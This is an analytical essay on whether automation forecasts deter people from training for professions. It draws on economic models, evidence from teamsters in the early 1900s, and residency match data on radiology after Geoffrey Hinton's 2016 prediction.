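# How forecasts of automation affect who trains for a profession, and what happens to the supply of workers

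## How a prediction can change the number of people who train

An automation forecast is a prediction that machines will take over work people now do. Most research on the subject is about what happens to jobs and pay once the machines are in use. But people hear the forecast much earlier, and when a profession takes a long time to train for, students choose whether to enter it years before anyone can check whether the forecast was right. If enough of them choose something else, the profession ends up with fewer qualified workers even if machines never take over the work. Schools may also close courses in response to the forecast, and governments may fund fewer training places.

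Students have such forecasts in mind. Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* describes a survey of about 3,800 US college students in October 2025. Of those taking a bachelor's degree, 42% had given at least a fair amount of thought to changing their major because of AI, and 16% of all the students said they had already changed. Gallup recruited the students from an opt-in online panel. The 16% includes both people who left a field because of AI and people who moved towards one, so the survey is poor evidence of which professions lose students, though it is decent evidence that students pay attention to forecasts.

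### What a machine can do and how many workers a job needs

A capability forecast predicts what a machine will be able to do and by when. An employment forecast predicts how many workers an occupation will need, which depends on more than what machines can do. People still often base employment forecasts on capability alone. When the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton advised in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, he based the advice on how well he expected software to read scans soon.

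Many readers also took the most quoted number in the field as a forecast of job losses. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, at Oxford, estimated that 47% of US jobs were automatable given what technology could do. Frey has since objected, in the Oxford Martin School's *Automation and the future of work*, that the study "wasn't even a prediction". It gave no dates and did not estimate how many jobs employers would automate.

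Later studies mostly measure exposure, which *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) defines as the working time that current technology could save. They usually score each task in an occupation and average the scores. This average can mislead because two jobs with the same score may fare quite differently if one contains a bottleneck, a step that only a person can do and on which the value of all the other steps depends. The outcome also depends on how closely the tasks are linked. Garicano, Li and Wu, whose argument appears in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), distinguish weak bundles of tasks from strong ones. A firm can remove one task from a weak bundle and leave a narrower job. Tasks in a strong bundle are worth more when one person does them together, so the job can survive more or less whole.

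Even if software can do a task, it also has to cost the employer less than the worker does, including the cost of installing it and checking its output. The law may require a licensed person to sign the result. Even without such a law, a task that AI can do may need a human verdict, and somebody has to be employed to give it. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) includes this need for a human verdict in its model of labour demand.

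Then there is demand for the product. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, imagine an occupation that produces reports from ten units of software (A) and ten units of analyst time (H). Output is

Y = [0.5A^ρ + 0.5H^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where ρ sets how easily software can replace analysts. The firm starts with ten reports, and then its software doubles in efficiency. If software and analysts are strong complements (ρ = −1), the same staff turn out 13.3 reports. If they are close substitutes (ρ = 0.8), the figure is 14.8. Steele and Cruz use the example to compare output, but the formula also gives the staffing. Should customers still want only ten reports, the firm needs 6.7 units of analyst time in the first case and 1.8 in the second. If cheaper reports bring in a third more orders, the firm with complementary software keeps all its analysts, whereas the other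 would need orders to rise by nearly half. The gain in machine capability is identical throughout.

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) separates exposure, adoption, the reassignment of tasks and the change in employment into distinct stages. A forecaster can be right about exposure and still be wrong about employment. A student looking for an employment forecast will mostly find exposure scores, and the scores conflict. Steele and Cruz compared six sets of projections, found marked disagreement, and averaged five models, including one of their own, to give career seekers a steadier measure. Averaging is a reasonable way to handle noisy measures, but the result is still a measure of exposure.

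### The pipeline as a stock with flows

The training pipeline is the sequence from choosing a field through study and supervised training to qualified work. It feeds a stock, which is everyone now working in the profession. People join the stock when they qualify (or arrive from abroad, or from another job) and leave it when they retire, die or quit. Pashigian (1976), in *The Market for Lawyers*, wrote out the bookkeeping for American law. Leaving aside a random term for late finishers, it is

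L(t) = (1 − d) × [L(t−1) + N(t)], with N(t) = c × F(t−3)

Here L is the number of practising lawyers, N is new admissions to the bar, d is the fraction of lawyers who leave, F is the number of first-year law students and c is the proportion of those students who finish and pass the bar examination three years later. Pashigian put c at 0.26 in 1938 and 0.7 in 1969, though many who failed at first passed later. A forecast that deters students today therefore has no effect on the number of lawyers for three years, and after that its effect comes through F, which is small compared with L.

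An invented example shows how small the effect can be. A profession has 40,000 workers, and each year 1,200 people enter and 1,200 leave. (Entry means the number of people who start training for, or take up, an occupation in a given period.) A forecast puts students off, and entry falls by 14% for five years. That removes 168 people a year, or 840 in all, which is about 2% of the workforce. The real loss would be somewhat smaller, since some of the 840 would have dropped out. Meanwhile, the need for the profession's work grows by 4% a year, or about 22% over five years, which requires some 8,700 extra workers. By the time the missing entrants would have qualified, the profession is about 9,500 workers short. The forecast accounts for only 840 of these, so it would be a mistake to blame it for the whole shortage, about nine-tenths of which comes from the growth in need.

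Newcomers' beliefs change the size of an occupation much faster when turnover is high. If entry stayed 14% lower permanently, the number of workers would eventually fall by 14% too, but getting halfway there would take more than twenty years if 3% of workers left each year. In an occupation where 30% leave each year, the number would fall by nearly 12% in five years.

Limits on training places can keep a forecast from changing how many people train. Where applicants outnumber places, a scare may reduce applications while every place still fills. The more useful measure is then the fill rate, the share of offered places that people take up. According to Pashigian, law school enrolment was slow to follow demand because the American Bar Association restricted new schools and existing schools gained little by expanding.

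### Why newcomers react more than incumbents

Economists treat the choice of an occupation as a comparison of lifetime pay. A graduate who goes to law school gives up three years of earnings, so in Pashigian's model a lawyer must earn at least (1 + r)³ times what other graduates earn, where r is the normal rate of return. If r is 10%, that is about a third more.

Salman (2025), in *End of the Road?*, adds the risk of displacement by machines. A worker stays in occupation i, and does not move to occupation j, if

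w_i / (r + δ) ≥ w_j / r − c

where w is yearly pay, r is now the interest rate, δ is the risk of displacement as the worker sees it, and c is now the cost of switching. Dividing a year's pay by r gives the present value of receiving it for ever, and adding δ to r shrinks that value. Newcomers have nothing to switch from, so for them c is zero.

Suppose a safe job pays $50,000 a year and the interest rate is 5%, which makes the safe career worth $1 million. A student who puts the risk of displacement at 2% a year will want $70,000 from the threatened job. An incumbent who would lose $200,000 in retraining and seniority by switching will stay for anything above $56,000. If the threatened job pays $60,000, the incumbent stays and the student chooses another career. The extra $20,000 the student wants is an obsolescence rent, the additional pay needed to draw people into an occupation that may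 soon lose its value. NBER's *Occupational Choice in the Face of Technological Disruption* applies the term to the horse-team drivers of the early 1900s. This calculation overstates the rent because it assumes that careers never end and that displaced workers never earn again, when most would find another job. Even with those assumptions corrected, the student would want more pay than the incumbent.

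Young people also have more years of pay at stake. In a poll that SurveyMonkey (2026) ran with CNBC, 31% of those enrolled in school had changed or considered changing their target industry because of AI, compared with 23% of workers overall. Because δ is a belief, a respected person's forecast can raise it overnight, whether or not the forecast is sound.

### The cobweb cycle

Students also respond to the current job market, and this alone can produce large swings in entry. Because they qualify years after they choose a profession, shortages and surpluses of workers can alternate in what is called a cobweb cycle. Richard Freeman, a Harvard economist, described this pattern for lawyers in *Legal Cobwebs* (1975) and for engineers in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976). The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways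 of Engineers* (2018) uses the founding of NASA in 1958 as its example. Demand for engineers jumps, but training new ones takes years, so pay jumps too and employers complain of a shortage. High pay attracts students, who graduate together four years later. Pay then drops, and people start to talk of a glut. Enrolment falls, and after another four years engineers are scarce again.

Freeman's equations include no expectations about the future. *Engineering Undergraduate Enrollment and the Engineering Labor Market* (Syverson, 1988) explains that, in these equations, first-year enrolment rises with the current starting salary of engineers and falls with pay in other professions. The starting salary falls when the latest graduating class is large, and rises with research spending and the output of durable goods. The original version closely fitted the years 1948 to 1967, but the fit is a little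 less impressive than it sounds because it rests on only twenty yearly observations. But first-year engineering enrolment did swing. It dropped to about 30,000 soon after 1948, climbed to 80,000 during the 1950s, slumped in the early 1970s and then rose to a peak in 1982.

Pashigian doubted that students would keep making the same mistake. Anyone who noticed the cycle could enrol during the glut and graduate during the shortage, and law graduates facing a bad market could take other business jobs. The evidence on lawyers is mixed. Little (1989), in *The Market for Lawyers in British Columbia*, tested both models on data from 1951 to 1983 and found that Freeman's fitted better and that the market corrected itself after a lag of about four years.

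The main reply to Freeman's model of engineers came from Ryoo and Rosen's *The Engineering Labor Market* (2004). In their model, students choose engineering based on the career earnings they expect, and they consider how many other engineers they will compete with when they graduate, so a large class already in school deters the next one. According to the National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment*, which discusses an earlier version of the model, Ryoo and Rosen tried several accounts of how students form expectations, including the pure cobweb, in which only current wages count. They concluded that students look forward, and that supply should therefore swing less than Freeman's model implies. Enrolment was still "remarkably sensitive" to career prospects. They also concluded that subsidies to build up talent ahead of demand are a mistake unless governments know more about the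 future than people in the market do.

Students in Freeman's model look at this year's starting salary and would ignore a warning about machines in ten years' time, while those in Ryoo and Rosen's model would act on it. The more students look ahead, the more a forecast can influence them, which steadies the market if the forecast is sound and unsettles it if not. Ryoo and Rosen's evidence for foresight comes from the ordinary ups and downs of engineering, whereas the arrival of a machine that replaces a profession would be a turning point in demand. Participants in the National Academies discussion noted that such turning points become visible in the data only years afterwards. Freeman's work also suggests another explanation for any fall in enrolment that follows a forecast, since pay or vacancies may have dropped already.

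### From a forecast to a shortage

A self-fulfilling forecast becomes true because people act on it. A self-defeating forecast becomes false because people act on it. Salman suggests how the former could happen in trucking: people avoid the work, labour costs rise, and firms have more reason to automate. The latter is the familiar story in which a predicted surplus of workers scares off students and ends in a shortage. For that story to be true of any profession, five things must have happened:

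1. Students, schools or governments heard the forecast.
2. They changed their beliefs about the occupation.
3. Entry fell.
4. The qualified supply fell below what it would otherwise have been.
5. A shortage followed that would not otherwise have occurred.

Surveys can show that people heard a forecast and believed it. To show that the forecast lowered entry, researchers need counts of actual entrants, preferably compared with entry into occupations that weren't predicted to be automated, because a recession or a cobweb cycle can also lower entry. Even if entry falls, the supply of workers may hold up because older workers can delay retirement and employers can recruit from abroad. The National Academy of Engineering points out that employers can bring in engineers on temporary visas within about a year, whereas training new ones takes four years.

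The shortage itself is the hardest part to attribute to a forecast. A shortage here means fewer workers than employers need at current pay, and whether one exists can depend on whether it is measured by vacancies, pay, waiting times or a staffing standard. Shortages also arise even when nobody has misjudged the future. Kenneth Arrow and William Capron, whose 1959 article Syverson summarises, used the term "dynamic shortage" for cases where demand grows faster than employers can raise pay and students can train. The invented profession of 40,000 meets the first four conditions but not the fifth, because even without the forecast it would have been 8,700 workers short, instead of 9,500.

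## Horse-team drivers, 1900 to 1930: young workers left before the trucks came

In the early 1900s, teamsters carried freight around American cities with horses and wagons. They had plenty of warning that motor trucks might take over. Thomas Edison said in 1895 that it was only a question of time, and the first commercial truck was sold in 1897. But Americans had registered only about 10,000 trucks by 1910, compared with nearly 460,000 cars. By 1920 they had registered over a million trucks.

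In *Obsolescence Rents*, Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues (2024) studied what teamsters did during a period of "anticipatory dread", when workers expect a technology to cut demand for their occupation but it has not yet done so. Driving a team took skill but not years of study, so the case doesn't show what happens in occupations that require long training. It is a good case for studying the simpler question of whether people avoid an occupation because they expect machines to take it over.

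### Why pay rises before the machines arrive

In the model that Cavounidis and colleagues built, people work for two periods, first young and then old. They choose an occupation when young and, in the simplest version, can never leave it. The more people there are in the occupation, the less each of them earns. In every period there is a constant probability, λ, that the new technology arrives and permanently lowers what employers will pay. A young person takes the job if

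(w_t − θ) + β(E[w_{t+1}] − θ) > 0

where w_t is pay now, E[w_{t+1}] is the pay he expects when old, β is the weight he gives to later pay, and θ is the lowest pay at which he would prefer this job to his next-best choice. A higher λ lowers the pay he expects when old, so fewer young people join at any given wage. With fewer workers available, employers have to pay more, and the increase is the obsolescence rent.

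Suppose that 1,000 young men start work in each period, and that the weekly pay they would need to become teamsters is spread evenly between $0 and $100. If they expect to earn an average of $30 a week, 300 of them join. The weekly wage is $60 minus 5 cents for every teamster in the trade. Once trucks arrive, it becomes $30 minus 5 cents per teamster. While people are expecting trucks, there is an even chance that trucks will arrive by the next period. To keep the sums simple, β is 1.

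| Stage | Young men joining | All teamsters | Weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody expects trucks | 300 | 600 | $30 |
| People expect trucks | 271 | 543 | $33 |
| Trucks have just arrived | 129 | 401 | $10 |
| Long after trucks arrive | 150 | 300 | $15 |

The rent here is $3. A young man who joins while people expect trucks earns $33 now and has an even chance of earning $33 or $10 later, so he can expect to average about $27. The rent makes up for only part of this risk, so 29 fewer young men join than before. Pay is lowest just after the trucks arrive, because the men who joined earlier cannot leave.

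Cavounidis and colleagues then assume that each worker has some chance of changing occupation on becoming old, after seeing whether the trucks have come. A man willing to drive a team for $30 a week turns the job down when young, because he expects it to pay only $27 on average. If the trucks still haven't come when he is old, he takes the job if he can switch, because he will retire before they can hurt him and it now pays more than $30, though newcomers like him pull the pay down a little from $33. Kevin Lang, one of the four economists, summarized the prediction for GBH (2024): "The wages should be rising, and we should see the occupation getting older."

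All this depends on the job being hard to leave. If workers could switch jobs at will, a young person would risk nothing by joining, and pay would stay at $30.

Economists already had a simpler explanation for why the workforce in a declining occupation gets older. Young people stop joining, while older workers stay because their skills are worth less elsewhere. Unlike anticipatory dread, this doesn't explain why older outsiders would join. If anticipatory dread is the cause, the ageing should also begin before demand falls.

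### Who joined and who left

Cavounidis and colleagues counted 421,983 teamsters in the 1910 census, 350,657 in 1920 and 177,815 in 1930. The number fell by 17% in the first decade and by nearly half in the second, roughly as the model predicts. But these totals are weak evidence, because teamsters' share of employed men was already falling between 1900 and 1910, when there were hardly any trucks. It fell from 1.75% to 1.38% in that decade and to 1.07% by 1920, a drop of a little over a fifth each decade.

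The ages of the men who entered and left the trade are better evidence. Using records that link the same men from one census to the next, the researchers calculated two rates for each age. The entry rate is the share of men in other jobs who had become teamsters ten years later. The retention rate is the share of teamsters still working ten years later who had stayed in the trade. For men who were 30 at the end of the decade, the entry rate in 1910–1920 was about 66% of the 1900–1910 rate, and the retention rate was about 80% of its earlier level. Both percentages rose with age and passed 100% among the oldest men, so older men were joining the trade more often than before, which is hard to explain with the simpler account of why the workforce aged.

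Cavounidis and colleagues checked whether older men in general had become less likely to change jobs by repeating the calculation for general labourers. Labouring was the most common previous job of men who became teamsters, and the most common new job of teamsters who left for work off the farm. Labourers' entry rates rose slightly with age in 1910–1920, but far less than teamsters' did, and otherwise there was no clear pattern by age.

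New driving jobs drew away few young horse-team drivers in the 1910s. Of the men aged 26 to 35 who left for other work that decade, only about 5% became truck or tractor drivers, and no more than that became chauffeurs, though chauffeuring was also booming. In the 1920s the share who became truck or tractor drivers reached 13%, compared with 5% among leavers aged 56 to 65, who more often went into farming or labouring. Older men have fewer working years left in which to benefit from learning a new job.

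Changes in how the census classified jobs are a more serious worry. From 1910 it coded some teamsters as labourers or deliverymen, so Cavounidis and colleagues searched the job each man had originally given for words such as "team" and "drayman". Their count of teamsters falls by 17% between 1910 and 1920, while the official figures, compiled on a different basis, fall by only 5%. The size of the early decline therefore depends a good deal on who counts as a teamster. The age pattern is harder to explain by reclassification, since the census would have had to misclassify young and old men differently.

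I'd be less confident about the timing if the only evidence were the 1920 census.

By then trucks had already begun to arrive. Truck registrations were 250,000 in 1916 and rose by almost 300,000 between 1918 and 1919, while the army was selling its surplus trucks. Some young men may have left because trucks had already taken their work, rather than because they expected that to happen. The workforce had also aged a little between 1900 and 1910, when *Scientific American* ran only six articles on anything recognisable as a motor truck. Newspapers stayed cautious about replacing horses until the end of the First World War. Nobody surveyed the teamsters, so we can only infer what they expected, and when, from what they did.

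Dressmakers and milliners are a second case, with somewhat clearer timing. The first version of *Obsolescence Rents* (Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues, 2023) found that the number of dressmakers and milliners working outside factories grew quickly until 1900, levelled off over the next ten years, and then collapsed as department stores sold ready-made clothes. According to the NBER, the proportion of young women in the two trades was already falling between 1900 and 1910, and employment halved in the 1910s. However, there are no pay figures for these trades, and the levelling off could mean that customers had already started to leave.

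### Pay, the war and the union

Cavounidis and colleagues measured pay using the union rates that the Bureau of Labor Statistics published each year. They compared drivers of two-horse teams in Boston, Chicago, New York, St Louis and San Francisco with trades that had paid fairly similar wages in the 1890s, including carpenters, painters and building labourers. Teamsters' pay began to rise relative to these trades in 1917. By 1919 their relative pay was 8.1% above its 1913–1916 level, a difference of borderline statistical significance. A year later it had dropped by 19.8%.

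The model predicts a rise followed by a crash, but the rise also coincides with American involvement in the war. If the war had simply created more freight to haul, railways should have carried more too, but their tonnage was flat from 1916 to 1920 apart from a dip in 1919. This check is useful but indirect, because teamsters worked locally. It also doesn't rule out that the war raised pay for heavy manual work in general, in which case teamsters would have gained on carpenters and electricians even without fearing trucks. Most of the comparison trades individually fit the predicted pattern, but building labourers, whose work was perhaps the most like a teamster's, do not.

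Union power seems a less likely explanation. The teamsters' union had enrolled fewer than 30% of teamsters even in 1920, and its president wrote in 1915 that unions could not expect higher wages year after year. More than half of its early members were in Chicago, where the union was most militant, but the results hold when Chicago is excluded. The low membership also means the pay figures describe a minority of teamsters. There is no usable data for 1901 to 1912, so nobody can tell whether pay rose when the dread is supposed to have begun.

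The evidence on age is therefore much stronger than the evidence on pay. Trucks did replace horses, so the young men who stayed away were right. If as many young men had joined as before, more of them would have been in the trade when pay collapsed.

### The same test with the 2013 risk scores

Cavounidis and colleagues then looked for dread in a case where the outcome was still uncertain, using the study behind the 47% figure. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) gave each of 702 occupations a probability of computerisation. They used a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical method that learns from labelled examples and then estimates probabilities for the rest. Occupations scored high if they needed little of three things that computers and robots did badly at the time: perceiving and handling objects in untidy surroundings, creative work, and social tasks such as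 persuasion.

Cavounidis and colleagues matched the scores to US survey data for the 301 largest occupations. Between 2005 and 2019, employment growth was 3.5% a year lower in an occupation scored 1 than in one scored 0, while weekly pay grew about 0.4% a year faster. The average age of its workers also rose eleven months more over the whole period.

These results matter more together than individually, because pay should have fallen along with employment if employers had needed fewer people, but risen if people were avoiding the work. To reduce the chance that computers had already cut demand, the researchers repeated the test on 171 occupations that had grown between 2005 and 2013, and then dropped those that shrank by more than 18% afterwards. Employment still grew more slowly in the high-scoring occupations, and pay still grew faster.

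Cavounidis and colleagues conclude that the evidence strongly favours a fall in supply, but that seems too confident. When they adjust for workers' age, education and other characteristics, the pay effect for 2005–2019 shrinks by more than half and is no longer statistically significant, although for 2013–2019 it barely changes. High scores were also most common in low-paid work, where pay rose quickly in the late 2010s as unemployment fell and many states raised their minimum wages. Pay in high-scoring jobs could therefore have grown faster even if workers did not dread automation.

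This also doesn't test how the 2013 study affected people's choices. Employment grew more slowly in high-scoring occupations in data that start eight years before the scores came out, and the difference was no larger after 2013. Workers may have seen the same threats as Frey and Osborne, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

Ability, as well as age, may affect who responds. *Automation risk and occupational choice* (2024), by Gonzalo Castex, Emma Chow and Evgenia Dechter, models how workers of different abilities react when they learn that one of two jobs may suffer a shock in the next period. Cavounidis and colleagues describe it as the closest work to their own, but it covers only the workers' side of the market, whereas the obsolescence rent comes from employers having to compete for fewer workers. Differences in ability also complicate the pay figures. Other research cited by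 Cavounidis and colleagues suggests that the workers who stay in declining industries are better than those who leave, in which case average pay can rise even if nobody receives a rent. The team tried to deal with this by following the same people over time. Pay still grew about 0.25% a year faster in the highest-scoring occupations, but for 2013–2019 alone the result was not statistically significant.

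More recent data on AI show little sign that workers are leaving exposed occupations. *AI and Jobs* (2025), by the US think tank EIG, found that the workers most exposed to AI were changing occupations no more often than in mid-2022, and less often than before the pandemic. Their moves into less exposed occupations had been declining since 2019. These figures combine all ages, so young people could be leaving while older ones stay. They also exclude students who never entered these occupations.

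### How well the scores predicted job losses

Frey and Osborne gave a vague time horizon, which Khaleej Times' *The AI revolution will change work. Nobody agrees how* quotes as "perhaps a decade or two". ITIF's *Oops* (2022) read the 47% figure as a forecast that those jobs would probably disappear within twenty years, and declared it wrong after nine. Coelli and Borland had already argued against relying on the predictions in *Behind the headline number* (2019). The figure has certainly failed as a forecast of mass job loss by now, but the scores also rank occupations, and that ranking has been more accurate.

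Cavounidis and colleagues found that by 2019, employment in an occupation scored 1 was about 18% lower than it would have been if it had grown since 2013 at the same rate as one scored 0. The gap was slightly larger among occupations that had been growing before 2013, so it wasn't just a continuation of existing declines.

An OECD study by Georgieff and Milanez (2021), *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation*, found a similar pattern across 21 countries. Employment grew in every country between 2012 and 2019, but by only 6% in high-risk jobs, compared with 18% in low-risk ones. This supports Frey and Osborne only indirectly, because the OECD used its own measure of risk. Hyee explains that this measure put just 14% of jobs at high risk on average, and 10% in the United States.

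The record since 2019 is less clear. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) followed 70 occupations to 2024. Average employment fell by 3% in the high-risk group and 6% in the moderate group, and rose by 8% in the low-risk group. Pay rose most in the high-risk group, by 26%, against 21% and 22% in the others, which looks like an obsolescence rent. But these averages are not weighted by the size of each occupation, and one small occupation, modelling, distorts them. Its employment rose by 131% and its pay by 124%, despite a risk score of 0.98. Without it, average employment in the high-risk group fell by about 6%, the same as in the moderate group, and pay rose by 23%, so most of the apparent rent disappears. The 70 occupations are also an odd selection, taken from lists of the jobs where Microsoft's Copilot is most and least useful.

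Outcomes varied widely among occupations. Telemarketing jobs, which scored 0.99, fell by 51%, while jobs for industrial truck and tractor operators, which scored 0.93, grew by 28%. A student choosing between the two would have learned almost nothing from the scores.

The two-decade forecast period that began in 2013 ends in 2033, so jobs with high scores may still disappear. The low scores have proved less accurate, because they relied on the assumption that machines would remain poor at creative and social work. Frey and Osborne gave writers a score of 0.04 and editors 0.06, and both are now listed among the occupations where Copilot is most useful. By 2024, employment had risen by 4% among writers and fallen by 1% among editors.

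## Radiology in North America: did a 2016 prediction put students off?

When people say a forecast made students wary of radiology, the medical specialty that interprets X-rays and other scans, they usually mean a few sentences that Geoffrey Hinton spoke on 27 October 2016. Hinton's research underlies deep learning, a kind of AI in which many-layered neural networks learn from examples. He was on a panel at a machine learning conference held at the Rotman School of Management in Toronto by Creative Destruction Lab, a programme for start-up companies. No single forecast is known to have made young men wary of driving horse teams in the same way.

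"People should stop training radiologists now," Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016. He called it "just completely obvious that within five years deep learning is going to do better ...", because it would get much more experience. He added, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." The New Republic (2024) and Quartz (2023) include the ten-year possibility, but many retellings omit it. The doctor and writer Siddhartha Mukherjee (2017) reports in *AI versus MD* that Hinton repeated the forecast to him, again saying it might take ten years.

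The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, remembers that nobody on stage objected. He considers Hinton's forecast of what AI would be able to do within Hinton's expertise, but says the advice to stop training people depended on many things outside it. Hinton has since said he meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*.

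A popular account is that the prediction put students off radiology. Marit Health's *The Radiology Shortage AI Was Supposed to Prevent* says that medical students "believed him and stopped applying", and that the prediction "didn't prevent a shortage, it caused one". Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, told the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2026 that the warning "scared people" away from radiology and "did harm". The radiology resident who wrote the New Republic article knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions. A few cases can't explain a national shortage, but American medicine keeps good records of how many people try to enter each specialty.

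### How the match works

After medical school, American doctors spend several years in residency, which is paid and supervised hospital training. They get their places through the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), a non-profit organisation. Students apply to programmes in the autumn, and the programmes interview some of them. Applicants and programmes then rank each other. An algorithm first tries to place each applicant in their top choice. A programme provisionally holds an applicant if it has room or prefers that person to someone it is already holding. Anyone turned down or dropped moves on to the next programme on their list, and the places become final when no more moves are possible.

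In 2026, 48,050 people submitted lists for 44,344 places across all specialties, and the algorithm filled 93.5% of the places, according to NRMP's *Results and Data 2026 Main Residency Match* (2026). Unmatched applicants then competed for the leftover places in a supplementary round, after which only 219 were still open. Most places that are empty on Match Day therefore have a trainee by the summer.

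"Applicants" can mean everyone who applies to a radiology programme or only those who go on to rank one. Some people who apply never rank a programme, often because they get no interviews. NRMP's *Results and Data 2018 Main Residency Match* (2018) warns that those who do rank one may have put it below another specialty. Most radiology places are in "advanced" programmes, which start a year after the match because trainees first do a year of general medicine. Interest is usually measured by the number of people who ranked at least one advanced programme. Adding those who ranked programmes that start immediately would count many people twice.

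| Match | People who applied | People who ranked an advanced programme | US seniors among those who ranked | Places filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | – | 1,543 | 1,117 | 99.3% |
| 2010 | – | 1,431 | 1,027 | 99.6% |
| 2011 | – | 1,299 | 940 | 96.6% |
| 2012 | – | 1,219 | 875 | 92.3% |
| 2013 | – | 1,307 | 865 | 94.8% |
| 2014 | – | 1,288 | 803 | 94.2% |
| 2015 | – | 1,141 | 680 | 86.3% |
| 2018 | 2,000 | – | about 1,000 | 99.1% |
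| 2019 | 1,800 | – | – | 98.4% |
| 2020 | 1,800 | – | – | 96.9% |
| 2021 | 1,900 | – | – | 98.5% |
| 2022 | 2,200 | – | – | 99.9% |
| 2023 | 2,400 | 2,014 | 1,175 | 100% |
| 2024 | 2,300 | 1,880 | 1,086 | 99.7% |
| 2025 | 2,200 | 1,759 | 1,038 | 98.4% |
| 2026 | 2,100 | 1,741 | 1,050 | 97.6% |

The figures up to 2015 come from the NRMP data in Shi's *May the Match Be Ever In Your Favor* (2015), and their fill rates cover advanced places only. The later fill rates cover all diagnostic radiology places, including a few for doctors who have already done some residency training. They combine counts from APDR, the association of American radiology programme directors, with those in AuntMinnie (2026) and NRMP's *Advance Data Tables 2026 Main Residency Match* (2026). Applicant numbers are approximate because most are worked out from APDR's ratios of places to applicants. The counts of people who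 ranked a programme from 2023 to 2025 come from Radiology Business' *Match Day 2025* (2025).

### Before and after the statement

The big fall in interest came before Hinton's prediction. Between 2009 and 2015 the number of US seniors ranking radiology dropped by 39%, and by 2015 about one advanced place in seven was empty on Match Day. Shi, who matched that year, blamed a job market stagnant since the recession, lower use of imaging and the growth of remote reading. Interest had also fallen earlier, from 999 US seniors in 2001 to 757 in 2005, before climbing to the 2009 peak, a pattern that looks much like a cobweb cycle. Even in Marit Health's own figures, the low point, 3.8% of US seniors, came in 2015.

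Some medical students already feared AI before Hinton's prediction, though. Shi heard other students say that "machines are going to take over", along with complaints about pay, jobs and other specialties taking radiologists' work. That fear may explain some of the fall before 2016, but Shi treats the job market as the main cause, and the job market explains the timing better.

Interest then recovered. AuntMinnie's *New data from Match 2018 underscore radiology's rebound* (2018) reports that the minority of programmes that start straight after medical school filled 88.3% of their places in 2014, 93.4% in March 2016, seven months before the conference, and 100% in 2018. Advanced programmes filled 99.5% of their places in 2018. Most people in the 2017 match had applied before Hinton spoke, so 2018 was the first proper test of his influence. Student Doctor Network users discussing the official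 table in *2018 Radiology Match* put the number of US seniors ranking radiology at about 1,000. A forum is a weak source, but if they read the table correctly, the number had risen by nearly half in three years. *Recent Trends in Diagnostic Radiology Application and Match Rates*, by Futela, Malhotra and colleagues, also found that competition for places increased sharply between 2016 and 2018, with no consistent trend afterwards.

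The best evidence for the popular story comes from the next two years. The number of applicants fell by about a tenth between the 2018 and 2020 matches, and the number of places left empty on Match Day rose from 10 to 35. Newspapers published many articles about the end of radiology during this period, and it was too early for the pandemic to have had any effect. AI may well have put some people off. But even if it was responsible for every empty place in 2019 and 2020, that would be 53 places out of 2,263, or just over 2%, and the supplementary round probably filled most of them. Because programmes were adding places, the number they filled in the main match still rose, from 1,089 in 2018 to 1,099 in 2019 and 1,111 in 2020.

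Applicant numbers show little sign that the forecast mainly discouraged younger people, who were years away from choosing a specialty. The New Republic writer was in the third year of college in 2016. Students of that age reached the match from about 2022 onwards, as the number of applicants was climbing to its peak.

The shortage also came too early for Hinton to have caused it. A student who turned away from radiology in the 2018 match would otherwise have finished residency in 2023, and most radiologists then train for another year or two in a subspecialty. Quartz describes a global shortage of radiologists during the pandemic, when the people Hinton might have deterred would still have been in training.

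It is harder to estimate how many people would have chosen radiology without the forecasts, but other specialties offer a rough comparison. Pathologists also spend much of their time examining images, and people often name them as the next doctors AI will replace. Yet the number of US seniors ranking pathology rose from 237 in 2018 to 303 in 2026. Anaesthesiology, which few people associate with AI, grew even faster, from 1,180 to 1,800 US seniors in the programmes that start straight after medical school, although it increased its places there by half. Radiology barely grew over the same period, from about 1,000 to 1,050. The forecasts may have slowed radiology's growth a little, but they left hardly any places unfilled.

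### The fall since 2023

The number of people ranking an advanced radiology programme fell by about 14% between 2023 and 2026. It fell by close to 7% in the first year, 6% in the second and only 1% in the third. RT Medical (2026) reports that diagnostic and interventional radiology (in which doctors use scans to guide procedures) together filled 97.6% of their places in 2026, leaving 35 open. These figures exclude the places for doctors with earlier residency training.

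Francis Deng, a radiologist at Johns Hopkins and former NRMP board member, gave Radiology Business two possible reasons for the decline. One was uncertainty about AI, heightened by language models that can also interpret images. The other was that radiology had become very hard to get into, which would have put off weaker candidates and people who wanted it as a backup. He estimated applicants' chances by dividing all matches in radiology by the number of people who ranked an advanced diagnostic programme. On this measure, only 67% got a place in 2023, compared with 81% in 2025. The same calculation gives about 85% for 2026.

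The timing fits both explanations. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, after most people in the 2023 match had applied, so the decline began with the first students who could have been reacting to it. These students had also just seen a third of applicants fail to get a place.

Two details favour competition as the explanation. Deng expected interest to recover once students noticed that their chances had improved, and in 2026 the number of US seniors rose slightly, from 1,038 to 1,050. If fear of AI were the main cause, the decline should probably have got steeper as AI improved, but it nearly stopped. The fall has also been larger among everyone else who ranked radiology, about 18% compared with 11% for US seniors from MD-granting schools. These applicants mostly have worse odds of matching, so they have more reason to be deterred by competition. AI could still be one reason the total hasn't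 recovered.

Other figures make the decline look larger than it is. According to APDR, the average diagnostic programme received 33% fewer applications for the 2026 match than for the 2023 match, but the number of applicants fell by only 15.5%. A rule change caused most of the remaining drop. Applicants can now send "signals" to a limited number of programmes they prefer, so there is less point in applying everywhere, and the average applicant applies to about 20% fewer programmes.

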